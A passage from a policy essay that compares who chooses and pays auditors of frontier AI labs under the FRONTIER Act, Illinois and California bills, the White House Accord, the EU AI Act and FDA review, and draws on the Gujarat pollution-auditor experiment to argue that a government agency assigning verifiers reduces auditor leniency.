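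The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, explicitly covers internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the Commerce Department could suspend work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

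The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of outside check. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether it had followed its own safety framework, so a lab that had promised little could pass easily. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. The test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, which leaves much to the verifier's judgement. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

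The developer would hire both. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) forbids a company to hire a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, or to make the auditor's pay depend on the result. This would clearly rule out an auditor that owned shares in the lab. It's less clear whether it would rule out Accenture, whose interest in Anthropic comes from business contracts. The Act doesn't mention an auditor's donors, and it doesn't stop a lab from replacing a strict auditor after a year.

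The bill handles secrets better than the 2026 contracts do. A developer would have to publicly describe and justify each redaction and give the government an unredacted copy. Auditors would also have a right of access to staff, but the bill does not protect those staff for what they say. The June draft that preceded it, U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had a section against retaliation. That draft was later split into several bills.

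As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also have blocked states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would leave stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Neither version has become law.

One state law that might have disappeared is Illinois' SB 315, the first to require annual independent audits of compliance, starting in 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in the negotiations over it, and Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) quotes a reporter who thinks their involvement would reduce resistance to a federal law on the same model. Labs that help write an audit law know a good deal about what is practical, but they also help decide how much the auditor will see.

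California has tried two other designs. AB 1405, as first proposed, would make AI auditors register with the state. SB 813, in its original form, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify models and would give developers who volunteered for certification some protection from lawsuits. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, with OpenAI's support, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

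The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the weakest of these arrangements. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce the promise. Within two weeks, Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissals show how dangerous this approach is. The facts of the dismissals are in dispute, so the accord's lack of penalties is better evidence of the danger.

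| Arrangement | Status | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| American drug approval | In force | The FDA, which uses its own staff | Taxpayers and drug company fees |
| EU AI Act | Powers in force since August 2026 | The Commission | The Commission |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Presumably the lab | Presumably the lab |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Bill | The lab | The lab |
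| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Bill | The lab, from those the government licenses | Presumably the lab |
| California AB 1405 | Original proposal | Whoever orders the audit, from a state register | Not fixed |
| California SB 813 | Original proposal | The lab, from bodies the state approves | Presumably the lab |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | The lab | The lab |

The FDA's example suggests that who chooses the reviewer matters more than who pays for the review. Drug companies' fees cover much of the cost of reviewing their products, but a company cannot choose a more lenient agency to review its application.

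Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed these rules for about half of 473 factories. Those factories got an auditor at random, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories reduced their pollution.

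The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement that a model is safe. But Congress could copy the assignment rule with a small change to the FRONTIER Act. The Commerce Department would already license the verifiers, and it could also assign each one to a lab.
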